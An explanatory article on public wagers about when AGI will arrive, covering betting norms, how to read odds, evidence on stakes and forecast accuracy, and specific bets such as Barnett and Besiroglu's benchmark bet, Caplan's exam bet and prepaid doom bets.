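# Public bets on when artificial general intelligence will arrive

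## What a public bet on AI timelines is, and the case for making one

A public bet on AI timelines is a wager that people make openly, under their own names, about when powerful artificial intelligence will arrive or what it will be able to do by a given date. These bets are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2045.

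There is no agreed test for AGI, so bettors have to write their own resolution criteria, the conditions that decide who has won. Some try to define AGI itself. Others make a proxy bet on something measurable that should come before AGI or falls short of it, such as economic growth, unemployment or an AI system's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

The simplest public bet is a wager between two named people. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine learning engineer who had left industry for AI safety research, heard the analyst Samo Burja say on a podcast that AGI was perhaps 20 to 50 years away and would not come in the next five. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against Burja's $100 that it would come within five years, and suggested settling the bet with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A commenter still complained that he had not set clear criteria.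 Wagers like this cost almost nothing to set up, but they carry counterparty risk, the chance that the loser cannot or will not pay.

A prediction market lets many people bet on the same question by trading contracts. On Manifold, users buy YES or NO shares in a proposition such as "Will AI generate a feature-length film by 2028?" A share pays its face value if its holder is right and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read as a probability. Manifold's currency, Mana, is play money that users can donate to charity but cannot exchange for cash (*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, 2026). Polymarket and Kalshi run similar markets with real money.

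### Reading the odds

Someone who stakes *a* to win *b*, and who thinks the chance of winning is *p*, expects to gain *pb* and lose (1 − *p*)*a*. These are equal at the break-even probability, *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Staking $1 to win $4 breaks even at 20 percent. Staking $1,500 to win $500 breaks even at 75 percent. One person accepted those stakes in 2022, after Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. The formula also applies to shares in a prediction market, since paying 20 cents for a share that pays a dollar if it wins means staking 20 cents to win 80.

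An onlooker can infer from an accepted bet only that the bettors' probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even figure. If that figure is 75 percent, the bettors might believe 76 and 74 percent, or 99 and 5. Lopsided odds reveal even less about one of them. Helm-Burger staked $1,000 to win $100, so he needed to be 91 percent sure of AGI within five years for the bet to be worthwhile, while Burja needed to see only a 9 percent chance that it would not arrive. Someone who thought AGI within five years very likely could therefore have taken Burja's side. The offer doesn't prove that Helm-Burger was 91 percent sure either, because he said he chose 10:1 odds to make a small bet interesting.

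A long wait also makes a bet harder to interpret. A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer pointed out that the winner would have locked up money for eight years to earn 33 percent, or about 3.7 percent a year. At 7 percent a year, $1,500 would grow to nearly $2,600 in that time, more than the $2,000 that even someone certain to win would collect. This objection applies only if the bettors hand over their stakes in advance. If each keeps the money until the end, the other side could go broke or lose interest during the eight years.

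The two sides may also value the money differently. If a bettor expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them once AGI has arrived, the $500 prize is worth only $250 to them, and the break-even probability on a $1,500 stake rises from 75 to about 86 percent. For someone who expects doom (human extinction, or a comparable permanent catastrophe, caused by AI), the prize is worth nothing, so some bettors use prepaid bets. The person who does not expect doom pays first and gets the money back with a premium if the world survives.

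### Where the norm came from

People have long used wagers to answer disputed claims. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, quoted an example from about 1651. Chemical physicians, shut out of teaching in the British schools, challenged the established doctors to a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 sick poor people by lot, treat half each, and settle the bet by counting the funerals.

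Hanson complained that academics gain more from telling a good story than from being right. He proposed markets in "idea futures", where academics would back their claims with at least token bets and someone would keep statistics on how well they did. His main example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930. By offering a token bet at 1-4 odds, Wegener could have asserted at least a 20 percent chance of vindication. His opponents would then have had to accept that figure or spend money to lower it, because ridicule alone would not have changed it.

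Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, turned the idea into a personal code in *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), modelled on an oath in *Game of Thrones*. Anyone who takes Caplan's oath promises to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" when challenged, to state any caveats before the bet rather than after losing it, and to pay promptly.

Six months later Nate Silver, whose model gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election, offered a bet to one of his critics. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which published his blog, disapproved. Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that the newspaper ought to require such bets. Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1, so a coin toss could decide which side he got. Tabarrok also suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's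 salary on a randomly chosen side and reveal which only after the election, so that Silver would have a stake in his accuracy but not in who won.

The norm caught on among users of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and in risks from AI. The page on betting that it shares with the Alignment Forum says that people should either accept a bet they are offered or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. It allows exceptions, such as when someone doubts that the other side will pay. Forum users mostly welcomed bets on timelines. Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer to dispute an alarmed post, and its writer praised the offer as constructive and accepted it. Others complained that the offer came without arguments, but Barnett thought that demanding arguments would discourage people from betting.

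Most social circles have no such norm. Hanson later explained this in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* by arguing that an offer to bet signals much besides confidence. It can look like hostility, greed or poor control over one's spending, and it seems to favour whoever has more money.

### The argument that bets discipline forecasts

The case for betting rests on four premises: stakes make careless claims costly, agreeing on terms forces people to be precise, a public record lets others score the predictions, and offering a bet shows where two people disagree. A person can accept some of these premises and reject others.

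People who talk carelessly should lose more bets than people who do not, which is what Tabarrok meant by a tax. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), the economics blogger Noah Smith described how he had avoided this tax. He had bet Brad DeLong, at 50-to-1 odds, that US inflation would pass 5 percent by July 2015. Anyone who knew only of that bet would have concluded that Smith put the chance above 2 percent. But he had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving 25-to-1 odds. If inflation passed 5 percent, Smith would win 50 pizza dinners and owe 25; if it did not, he would lose one and win one. He could not lose overall, and neither bet revealed what he expected inflation to do. Smith argued more generally that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns, and that people also bet for ego, fun and publicity. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal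 Revolution with Tabarrok, agreed and likened small personal bets to sports loyalties.

Tabarrok answered in *Bets and Beliefs* that Smith's trick rarely works, because most bets create a new asset with nothing to trade against it. Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that ordinary people compartmentalise rather than manage their affairs as one portfolio, so the way to learn what someone thinks about inflation is to press them to bet on it. Both replies seem right about most bets. But many people who bet on AI timelines already hold one very large position, their career. Helm-Burger explained that he could not afford an impressive stake because he had given up a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety, a choice that is better evidence of his beliefs than a $1,000 bet.

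Drafting a bet can make a disagreement precise even if no money is staked. Don Geddis, a reader of the economics site Econlib, remarked that friends who try to draft a bet often find that they never disagreed and were talking past each other. Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* Caplan partly agreed, but argued that the norm taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

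A more awkward difficulty with AI is that the things people can define exactly are seldom the things they are arguing about. Barnett wrote that finding good concrete bets on timelines is "really damn hard", and he saw a huge gap between AI that does well on a handful of benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy. Two people can therefore draft flawless terms for a question that neither cares much about. Drafting can still be useful, because it can expose real disagreements about how AGI would arrive. The list of terms brought out one such disagreement when Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while robots still could not wash dishes. His critics had to explain how an AI might become very good at writing software, and so at improving itself, without being able to do that.

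In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan grants that a single win proves little and compares a long record to a tennis ranking. His own record stood at 14 wins out of 14 when he wrote. But counting wins ignores the odds. Someone who only takes bets that are 95 percent safe will win 14 in a row almost half the time, with no special insight. Scott Sumner, an economist who agreed with Caplan on most of the questions, wrote for Econlib in December 2024 that many of the bets were lopsided and that winning them was often "like stealing candy from a baby". Scoring returns instead of wins corrects for this. Hanson gave the example of Piers Corbyn, who bet on the weather against a bookmaker using the official British forecasters' odds. Over six months, Corbyn won 80 percent of about 25 bets a month, at an average return above 90 percent. That kind of record requires many bets that settle quickly, and bets on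 AGI are few and take a long time to settle.

The weakest premise is that public bets expose disagreement, because onlookers would have to infer doubt from a refusal. Sumner listed reasons for declining that have nothing to do with doubt: the aggravation of collecting from strangers, a dislike of competition, and a spouse who would not enjoy seeing thousands of dollars lost on a silly bet. One reader of Caplan's oath added that an open offer mainly attracts people who know more than the person making it. The odds offered may also fail to test the claim in dispute. Barnett and Besiroglu were responding to a post that gave dangerous AI a better than 30 percent chance of arriving within three to seven years, but their bet made sense only for someone who thought its conditions had at least a 50 percent chance of being met by one deadline and 75 percent by the other. A critic observed that someone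 could believe the post and still sensibly decline the bet. Barnett replied that the conditions fell well short of AGI, so a believer should have thought them much more likely than AGI itself. That may be true, but nobody had specified how much more likely. A refusal is informative when the person declining offers to bet at different odds.

### Stakes and accuracy in experiments

Cowen also objected more broadly, in a remark Hanson quoted in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, that science, journalism and corporate innovation have long done well mostly without small personal bets. Hanson replied that these institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Their disagreement can't be settled from history, but researchers have tested directly whether stakes change what people say and how often they are right.

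Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared a real-money exchange, TradeSports, with a play-money one, NewsFutures, over 208 American football games, using the last price before noon on the day of each game. The real-money favourites won 65.9 percent of the time and the play-money favourites 66.8 percent. The average error (the probability that traders gave to the losing team) was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a negligible difference. The researchers guessed that two effects cancel out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but play-money traders can gain the wealth to move prices only by having been right before. The NewsFutures traders did have a material incentive, since the richest could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

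Football may be a weak test because everyone has much the same information about it. *Prediction Without Markets* reports that the Las Vegas betting market predicts final scores only 3 percent better than a simple statistical model and 1 percent better than a poll of fans. Outside sport, real-money markets have been significantly more accurate than play-money ones.

Larger sums do not reliably make forecasts more accurate. For the 2024 US elections, *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets with about $2.4 billion in trades. PredictIt, which had historically capped positions at $850, got 93 percent of its markets right by their measure, against 78 percent for Kalshi and 67 percent for the much larger Polymarket. These totals cover platforms with different questions and traders, and the ranking is fragile. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives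 in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored daily forecasts in seven battleground states and found that Polymarket beat Kalshi in all seven, while both beat models built on polls. Donald Trump won all seven states, so a site that gave him higher odds scored better in each one. A smaller finding from the same paper may be more useful for AI bets. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, and their low trading volume weakened incentives and reduced accuracy.

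Experiments help explain how stakes affect what a person says. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with a partisan slant. They paid some participants small amounts for correct answers and for admitting that they did not know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. Much of the apparent disagreement had been partisan cheerleading, which people gave up when it meant losing money.

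Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested whether higher stakes reduce honest mistakes. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, such as working out the chance of cancer after a positive test when the disease is rare. The top bonus was $1.30 for some students and $130, more than a month's income, for others. Students offered the higher bonus spent about 40 percent longer on the problems but did measurably better on only one of the six tasks, a short quiz whose questions invite a wrong intuitive answer. Even with the higher bonus, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. A panel of 68 researchers and economics students had predicted a 25 percent improvement.

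Together, the two suggest that stakes make people more candid without making them much better at reasoning. A bet can stop a forecaster from claiming more confidence than they have, but a larger stake will probably not help one who sincerely misjudges how fast AI is moving.

All of this evidence comes from questions that settle soon. The football prices dated from a few hours before kick-off, the battleground scores covered the last month of a campaign, and the experimenters in the two payment studies already knew the right answers. Bets that take years probably still encourage candour, because bettors must consider the prospect of losing publicly when they write the terms, though a loss eight years away is easier to dismiss. It is less clear that such bets improve accuracy. The football traders could learn from 208 results in fourteen weeks, whereas someone who makes consecutive ten-year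 bets will see about four results in a working life. A long-dated market may also have the weak incentives that hurt forecasts for the House districts, since traders could earn a return on their money elsewhere. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged this problem in their offer and let takers replace the single long bet with consecutive two-year contracts until the resolution date.

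## Bets on test results: Barnett and Besiroglu, and Caplan's exams

In April 2022, after reading a week's worth of new AI papers, including Google's announcement of its language model PaLM, a LessWrong user posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The user urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers, to treat a better than 30 percent chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years as an emergency. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the claim was strongly overstated and feared that those leaders would act hastily. On 9 April they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. The next day the user withdrew the call for alarm but stood by the estimate for roughly human-level AI.

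Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones:

- A model scores above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing power that would cost $1 billion at cloud providers' prices.
- A model scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, without a calculator.
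- A model solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt and with code that passes every test case.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads them and stacks them in a cabinet without breakages, in less than 120 percent of the time a person takes.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

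Barnett said they had relied mostly on benchmarks so that people with different expectations about AI could take the bet. Some expect AI to transform the economy gradually, while others expect a sudden jump with almost no economic warning. He thought both groups would expect high test scores first.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if at most one of the seven milestones was met by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. The takers needed only two milestones, which helped them a good deal. If each milestone had a 25 percent chance of being met and all were independent, there would be a 56 percent chance of meeting at least two. But the milestones were correlated, because faster progress in AI would help with most of them, and strong correlation would lower that figure towards 25 percent.

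### Thirty percent against seventy-five

Critics objected that someone who believed the post could sensibly decline the bet, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a reader gave dangerous AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and was sure that two milestones would be met if it did. To reach the 75 percent confidence needed for the 2030 offer, the reader would also have to see a 64 percent chance of two milestones being met if dangerous AI did not arrive (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75), which nothing in the post implied. The even-odds offer required less confidence, but its deadline came before most of the three-to-seven-year window.

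Barnett argued that the milestones were easier than AGI. He also thought the even-odds bet directly challenged the post's claim that big changes would be obvious within three years. The post's writer answered that only MMLU and APPS seemed likely to be met in the world the post had imagined, though two milestones would have been just enough for Barnett to lose. He did lose, largely because the milestones were as easy as he had argued.

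Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. When Barnett announced this, he said he expected to lose the 2030 bet. This was consistent with offering it, since someone who stakes $500 to win $1,500 needs only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even, but it made the offer a much weaker prediction of slow progress than it had seemed.

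### How Barnett and Besiroglu lost

When they wrote the offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9 percent. Within three months, Google's Minerva model had passed 50 percent. Barnett then downloaded the dataset and read the problems. He had previously relied on other people's descriptions and on examples bloggers had picked. Many of the problems were simple enough for a calculator program to solve. The 6.9 percent had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already dated model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. A commenter offered a second bet with a replacement for MATH, but Barnett declined because he knew of no better dataset and had been careless the first time.

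In November 2022 Barnett said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Both paid years before the deadlines. Barnett could have held out under the written terms because, although GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, he doubted that it had passed 80 percent on every task. He preferred to settle because he thought any win would probably be on a technicality, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. One winner accepted the money but reserved the option of returning it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor".

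Barnett's retrospective criticized six of the seven milestones. He estimated that about 80 percent of MATH was "plug-and-chug" problems, so a model could score above 90 percent with only basic competence at competition mathematics. For APPS, DeepMind's paper on its programming system AlphaCode had shown that incorrect code could pass all the test cases. He also remarked that random guessing earns 25 percent on MMLU, so 80 percent would not show great competence. This objection is less convincing, because a model that knows 73 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80, so guessing adds only a few points. A commenter noted that average human raters score about 35 percent on MMLU and experts about 90.

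He had also failed to extrapolate from existing trends. MMLU scores were on course to pass 90 percent within a few years. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 128, easily enough to meet the second condition. He now agreed with a critic, Daniel Paleka, that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had probably exaggerated how hard it was to win a gold medal at the olympiad. He had wanted the Tesla condition to require human-level driving, but had not noticed that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. The dishwashing robot was the only prediction that still looked good to him.

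Benchmark scores can become misleading if the problems leak into training data, and the bet excluded results obtained that way. In 2024 one commenter cited a paper on MATH as significant evidence of such leaks. The researchers had altered the problems, and models did worse on the new versions. Another commenter replied that competition problems use convenient numbers, so changing the numbers can make the problems harder for people too, and the researchers had not tested people on the new versions.

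Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted his bet. A commenter suspected that many forum users did not believe in the short timelines they claimed to hold. Barnett's own explanation was that few of them had realised how weak some of the benchmarks were, because that was hard to see without digging into the details, which he had not done either.

The takers would have won both bets even without the concessions. Models passed 90 percent on MATH in 2024, and an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad. As of December 2026, models have probably met the MMLU and APPS conditions as well, but labs seldom publish results in the form the terms require. No known training run comes near 10^30 operations. Labs rarely disclose what they spend, so it is harder to establish whether a run has cost $1 billion. The robot and Tesla milestones appear not to have been met.

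### What the loss did to their timelines

Barnett forecast AI's abilities separately from its effects on the world. In March 2023 he wrote that, over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The wait he expected for exam-passing AI had shrunk from about nine years to two, while the wait for transformation had roughly halved. He thought that regulation, war and other setbacks could delay transformation long after the software was impressive.

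The bet accounts for only part of this, since Barnett said that the MATH breakthrough had moved his AGI median earlier by just a few years. He gave other reasons in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022). ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were not a strong barrier for language models, and his own forecasting model gave a median of 2037. He had underestimated how much companies would gain by spending more on training, and he now expected a regulatory delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20. His 2047 median was for the first year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent, or an event of similar significance.

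A commenter told him that he should accept the alarmed post's forecast of three to seven years because he had lost. But the loss doesn't justify adopting that forecast. If two milestones are certain to be reached when dangerous AI is near and 64 percent likely to be reached when it is not, reaching them raises the probability of short timelines from 30 percent to only 40 percent. If fewer than two had been reached, the probability would have dropped to zero, so the bet could provide much stronger evidence against short timelines than for them.

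The two losers' forecasts have since diverged. In a podcast debate described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett gave a median of about 2035 to 2040 for US economic growth above 5 percent, a much lower bar than his earlier 30 percent for the world. Besiroglu still put AGI at 2045 or later in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast from April 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) names him as an exception among forecasters, most of whom shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025. Despite his long timelines, he announced in spring 2025 that he would leave Epoch AI, the research group he had co-founded, for Mechanize, a start-up that Fortune reported was seeking "the full automation of the economy".

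### Settling a long bet in instalments

Barnett and Besiroglu adapted the two-year contracts they offered as an alternative from a procedure that Besiroglu had sketched in *Tamay's Shortform* in March 2022, which used five-year periods. Two people agree on odds for a distant event. When the period ends, each privately reports their current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both figures at once. Either person can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds.

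Suppose Ann buys a contract from Ben that pays $1,000 if AGI arrives by 2040, at a price that implies a 50 percent chance. Two years later, she reports a chance of 80 percent and he reports 60. The average is 70, so under the simplest version of the rule Ben pays her $200. He could lie and report 10 percent, which would lower the average to 45 and make Ann owe him $50. To discourage this, the contract requires each to accept sizeable further bets at the odds they report. If Ben reported 10 percent, Ann could buy more contracts from him at that price, even though he thinks the chance is 60 percent.

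MichaelStJules, a commenter, pointed out that one bettor could have to pay the other even if neither had learned anything. If Ann's estimate was 90 percent from the start and Ben's was 45, their honest reports would average 67.5, and Ann would collect $175. Besiroglu answered that in any bet the person with more favourable odds expects to gain more. That is true, but it makes an interim payment poor evidence of who is turning out to be right. Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that two people who think each other irrational would converge at all, and recommended betting on short-term events they disagree about.

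Barnett and Besiroglu did something similar informally when they conceded early, but they paid the full stake instead of a share proportional to how far opinion had moved.

### Caplan's midterms

Barnett took the optimistic side in his next bet on AI. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labor economics course, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan was unimpressed, as he believed that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and enthusiasm about AI looked like mass hysteria to him. Barnett found this reaction strange, because computers could barely produce a coherent sentence ten years earlier, and challenged Caplan to a bet.

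Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!* (2023), Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. If it earns an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the same. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, and they adjusted the terms for expected inflation. Because Caplan does the grading, Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another agreed economist, who can replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam with an older one. The bet is cancelled if more than four exams are replaced.

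Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm. Caplan gave it 73, the fourth-highest mark in the class and above the 60 needed for an A. He had expected perhaps a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He first worried that the model had seen the answers he had posted online, so he gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before. It got the highest mark in the class, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* he called the result "the real deal".

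Caplan still did not concede, because he gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. A separate trial, reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, suggests how luck could matter. Barnett put the same questions to GPT-4, graded the answers himself, and gave it a score of 66. The model correctly answered "true" to a question about credit markets and education in his trial, but "false" in Caplan's. If an AI had a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, independently, it would still fall short of five As in six exams about 11 percent of the time. Newer models should have a better chance than GPT-4 did.

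In July 2023, Caplan wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". A Manifold market listed alongside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* later gave Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning. He does not appear to have formally conceded, so the bet remains open until January 2029.

Unlike Barnett, who had misjudged tests he had not read, Caplan wrote and graded his own exams and knew exactly how hard they were, but he misjudged how fast AI would improve. When he announced the bet, one of his readers had pointed out the flaw in his method, which was that someone who always applies the base rate for new technologies will be right about 95 percent of the time but will miss every technology that matters. A second reader doubted that exam performance had much to do with the skills AI needs at work.

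### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave it 8 percent for the contests of 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. They staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if it happened, because he had thought it twice as likely, and Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if it did not. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access, according to a researcher quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The corresponding Manifold market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed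 the outcome. Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. He had also said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky about the nature of intelligence and the smoothness of progress.

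### Errors in the terms and errors in the forecast

Drafting the terms improved one of these forecasts before any result came in. Christiano first put the chance of a gold medal below 4 percent, then doubled it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, as he explained in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The same comment shows that he and Yudkowsky had never settled the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of one built before that summer's contest.

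Barnett and Besiroglu wrote much longer terms, with a page of rules for resolving disputes, but still did not check whether the tests were hard. Barnett later found a careless inflation adjustment in the $1 billion condition, and commenters asked whether the robot or the dishwasher had to wash the dishes. The larger mistakes became clear only when he began to lose. He could have found most of them in April 2022 by opening the MATH dataset and plotting past scores on MMLU. Caplan had no similar check available, because spending more time on the terms would only have taught him more about his own exams.

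## Bets on the end of the world: Caplan, Yudkowsky, Colbourn and Grilo

Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they are right, so the other side has to pay in advance. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, described such a bet in a post for Econlib (2012). He called it an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects a premium at once and pays out only if everything turns out fine.

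Suppose Bob, who expects the world to survive, pays Alice $100 today, and she must repay $200 if he is right. She gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 otherwise, so she breaks even at a 50 percent chance of doom. This assumes that she values a dollar equally at both dates and earns nothing on the money in between, but neither assumption holds for the people who have made such bets.

### The terms

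In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans do not control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even if an AI had killed almost everyone. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200.

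Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he allowed that readers might draw conclusions from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit Caplan's record by getting him to bet on the world's survival.

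The second bet was larger. Greg Colbourn, an investor, supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. He thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90 percent likely to cause doom. He had spent nearly a year on X offering a prepaid bet of up to $250,000, and had found one taker, for about $30. Vasco Grilo then accepted a version of the bet, which he announced in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but now preferred animal welfare and wanted to raise more money for it.

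Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Colbourn would have preferred a five-year term but shortened it to get the bet made. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so by Colbourn's own estimate the bet was slightly worse than break-even for him.

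In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Colbourn had become the first person since Yudkowsky to accept his terms. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan argued that AI had advanced so quickly since 2017 that pessimists should find the bet even more attractive. But the window has shrunk from thirteen years to less than four, so a pessimist would find it more attractive only if they thought the yearly risk had risen enough to more than offset the shorter window. All three bets remain open in December 2026.

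In each bet the pessimist repays twice what he received, so the implied real interest rate *r* over *T* years satisfies (1 + *r*)^*T* = 2. Yudkowsky is paying about 5.5 percent a year, and Colbourn is paying Grilo about 21 percent. The rate on Colbourn's bet with Caplan is between about 19 and 22 percent, depending on when in the first half of 2026 Caplan paid. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

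Grilo calculated that he needed only a 60 percent chance of being paid. He assumed that his €10,000 would otherwise have grown by 5 percent a year after inflation in a global share fund, or about 20 percent by January 2028, whereas Colbourn had promised to double it (1.2 ÷ 2). He expected to receive about 90 percent of the benefit. He would break even if the combined chance of extinction and default were 40 percent, so someone who trusted Colbourn completely could have taken Grilo's side while seeing a one-in-three chance of extinction. Caplan needed more certainty under the 2017 terms. At the same 5 percent return, $100 would nearly double in thirteen years, so he would have had to be 94 percent sure of getting his $200.

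### Why not take out a loan?

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's announcement, thought Colbourn had made a bad bet even judged by his own beliefs, because Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Scott Sumner had raised the same objection to the 2017 bet, asking whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended.

The objection works because extinction cancels ordinary debts too. Let *d* be the probability of doom before the deadline. The expected repayment on a €10,000 loan at interest rate *r* for *T* years is

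(1 − *d*) × €10,000 × (1 + *r*)^*T*.

The expected repayment on Grilo's bet is

(1 − *d*) × €20,000.

The bet and the loan both provide €10,000 now. The factor (1 − *d*) cancels because it appears in both, so the bet is cheaper only if (1 + *r*)^*T* exceeds 2. At 10 percent interest for 3.67 years, the borrower would owe about €14,200 on the loan, compared with €20,000 on the bet. The real gap is wider, because inflation raises what Colbourn owes Grilo but would not raise an ordinary debt. Anyone who can get the loan is therefore better off with it than with the bet, however likely they think doom is.

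Belief in doom still affects whether someone wants either debt. Few people would agree to pay 21 percent above inflation without a special reason, such as expecting never to repay, impatience, or a promising investment. Hanson pointed this out years earlier, when Yudkowsky proposed a market in which believers in a late apocalypse would pay believers in an early one until the predicted date, after which the payments would reverse. Hanson thought such a market would only reproduce interest rates, which reflect both people's beliefs about the future and their preference for having money sooner. Yudkowsky eventually agreed.

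Colbourn replied to Stein-Perlman that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, although he owned property and other investments. He could borrow against cryptocurrency through Aave, an automated lending service, at about 10 percent. He worried that the rate might pass 15 percent and that he might lose his collateral. Even at 15 percent he would have owed only about €16,700, so the interest rate alone does not justify the bet. The risk to his collateral is a better reason, since he could lose it if cryptocurrency prices crashed.

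He also believed that €10,000 would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028. That is a reason to want the money early, but a loan would have provided it just as soon.

Colbourn's main motive was publicity, which a private loan could not have brought him. He wanted to show how serious he was, and said it would be a win if the attention led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. If the world survived, the bet would cost him at least €5,800 more than the 10 percent loan, which was in effect the price of the publicity. The announcement drew a long discussion and several offers of further bets, but many of the offers came from effective altruists, and he had hoped for an opponent who thought the whole worry was nonsense.

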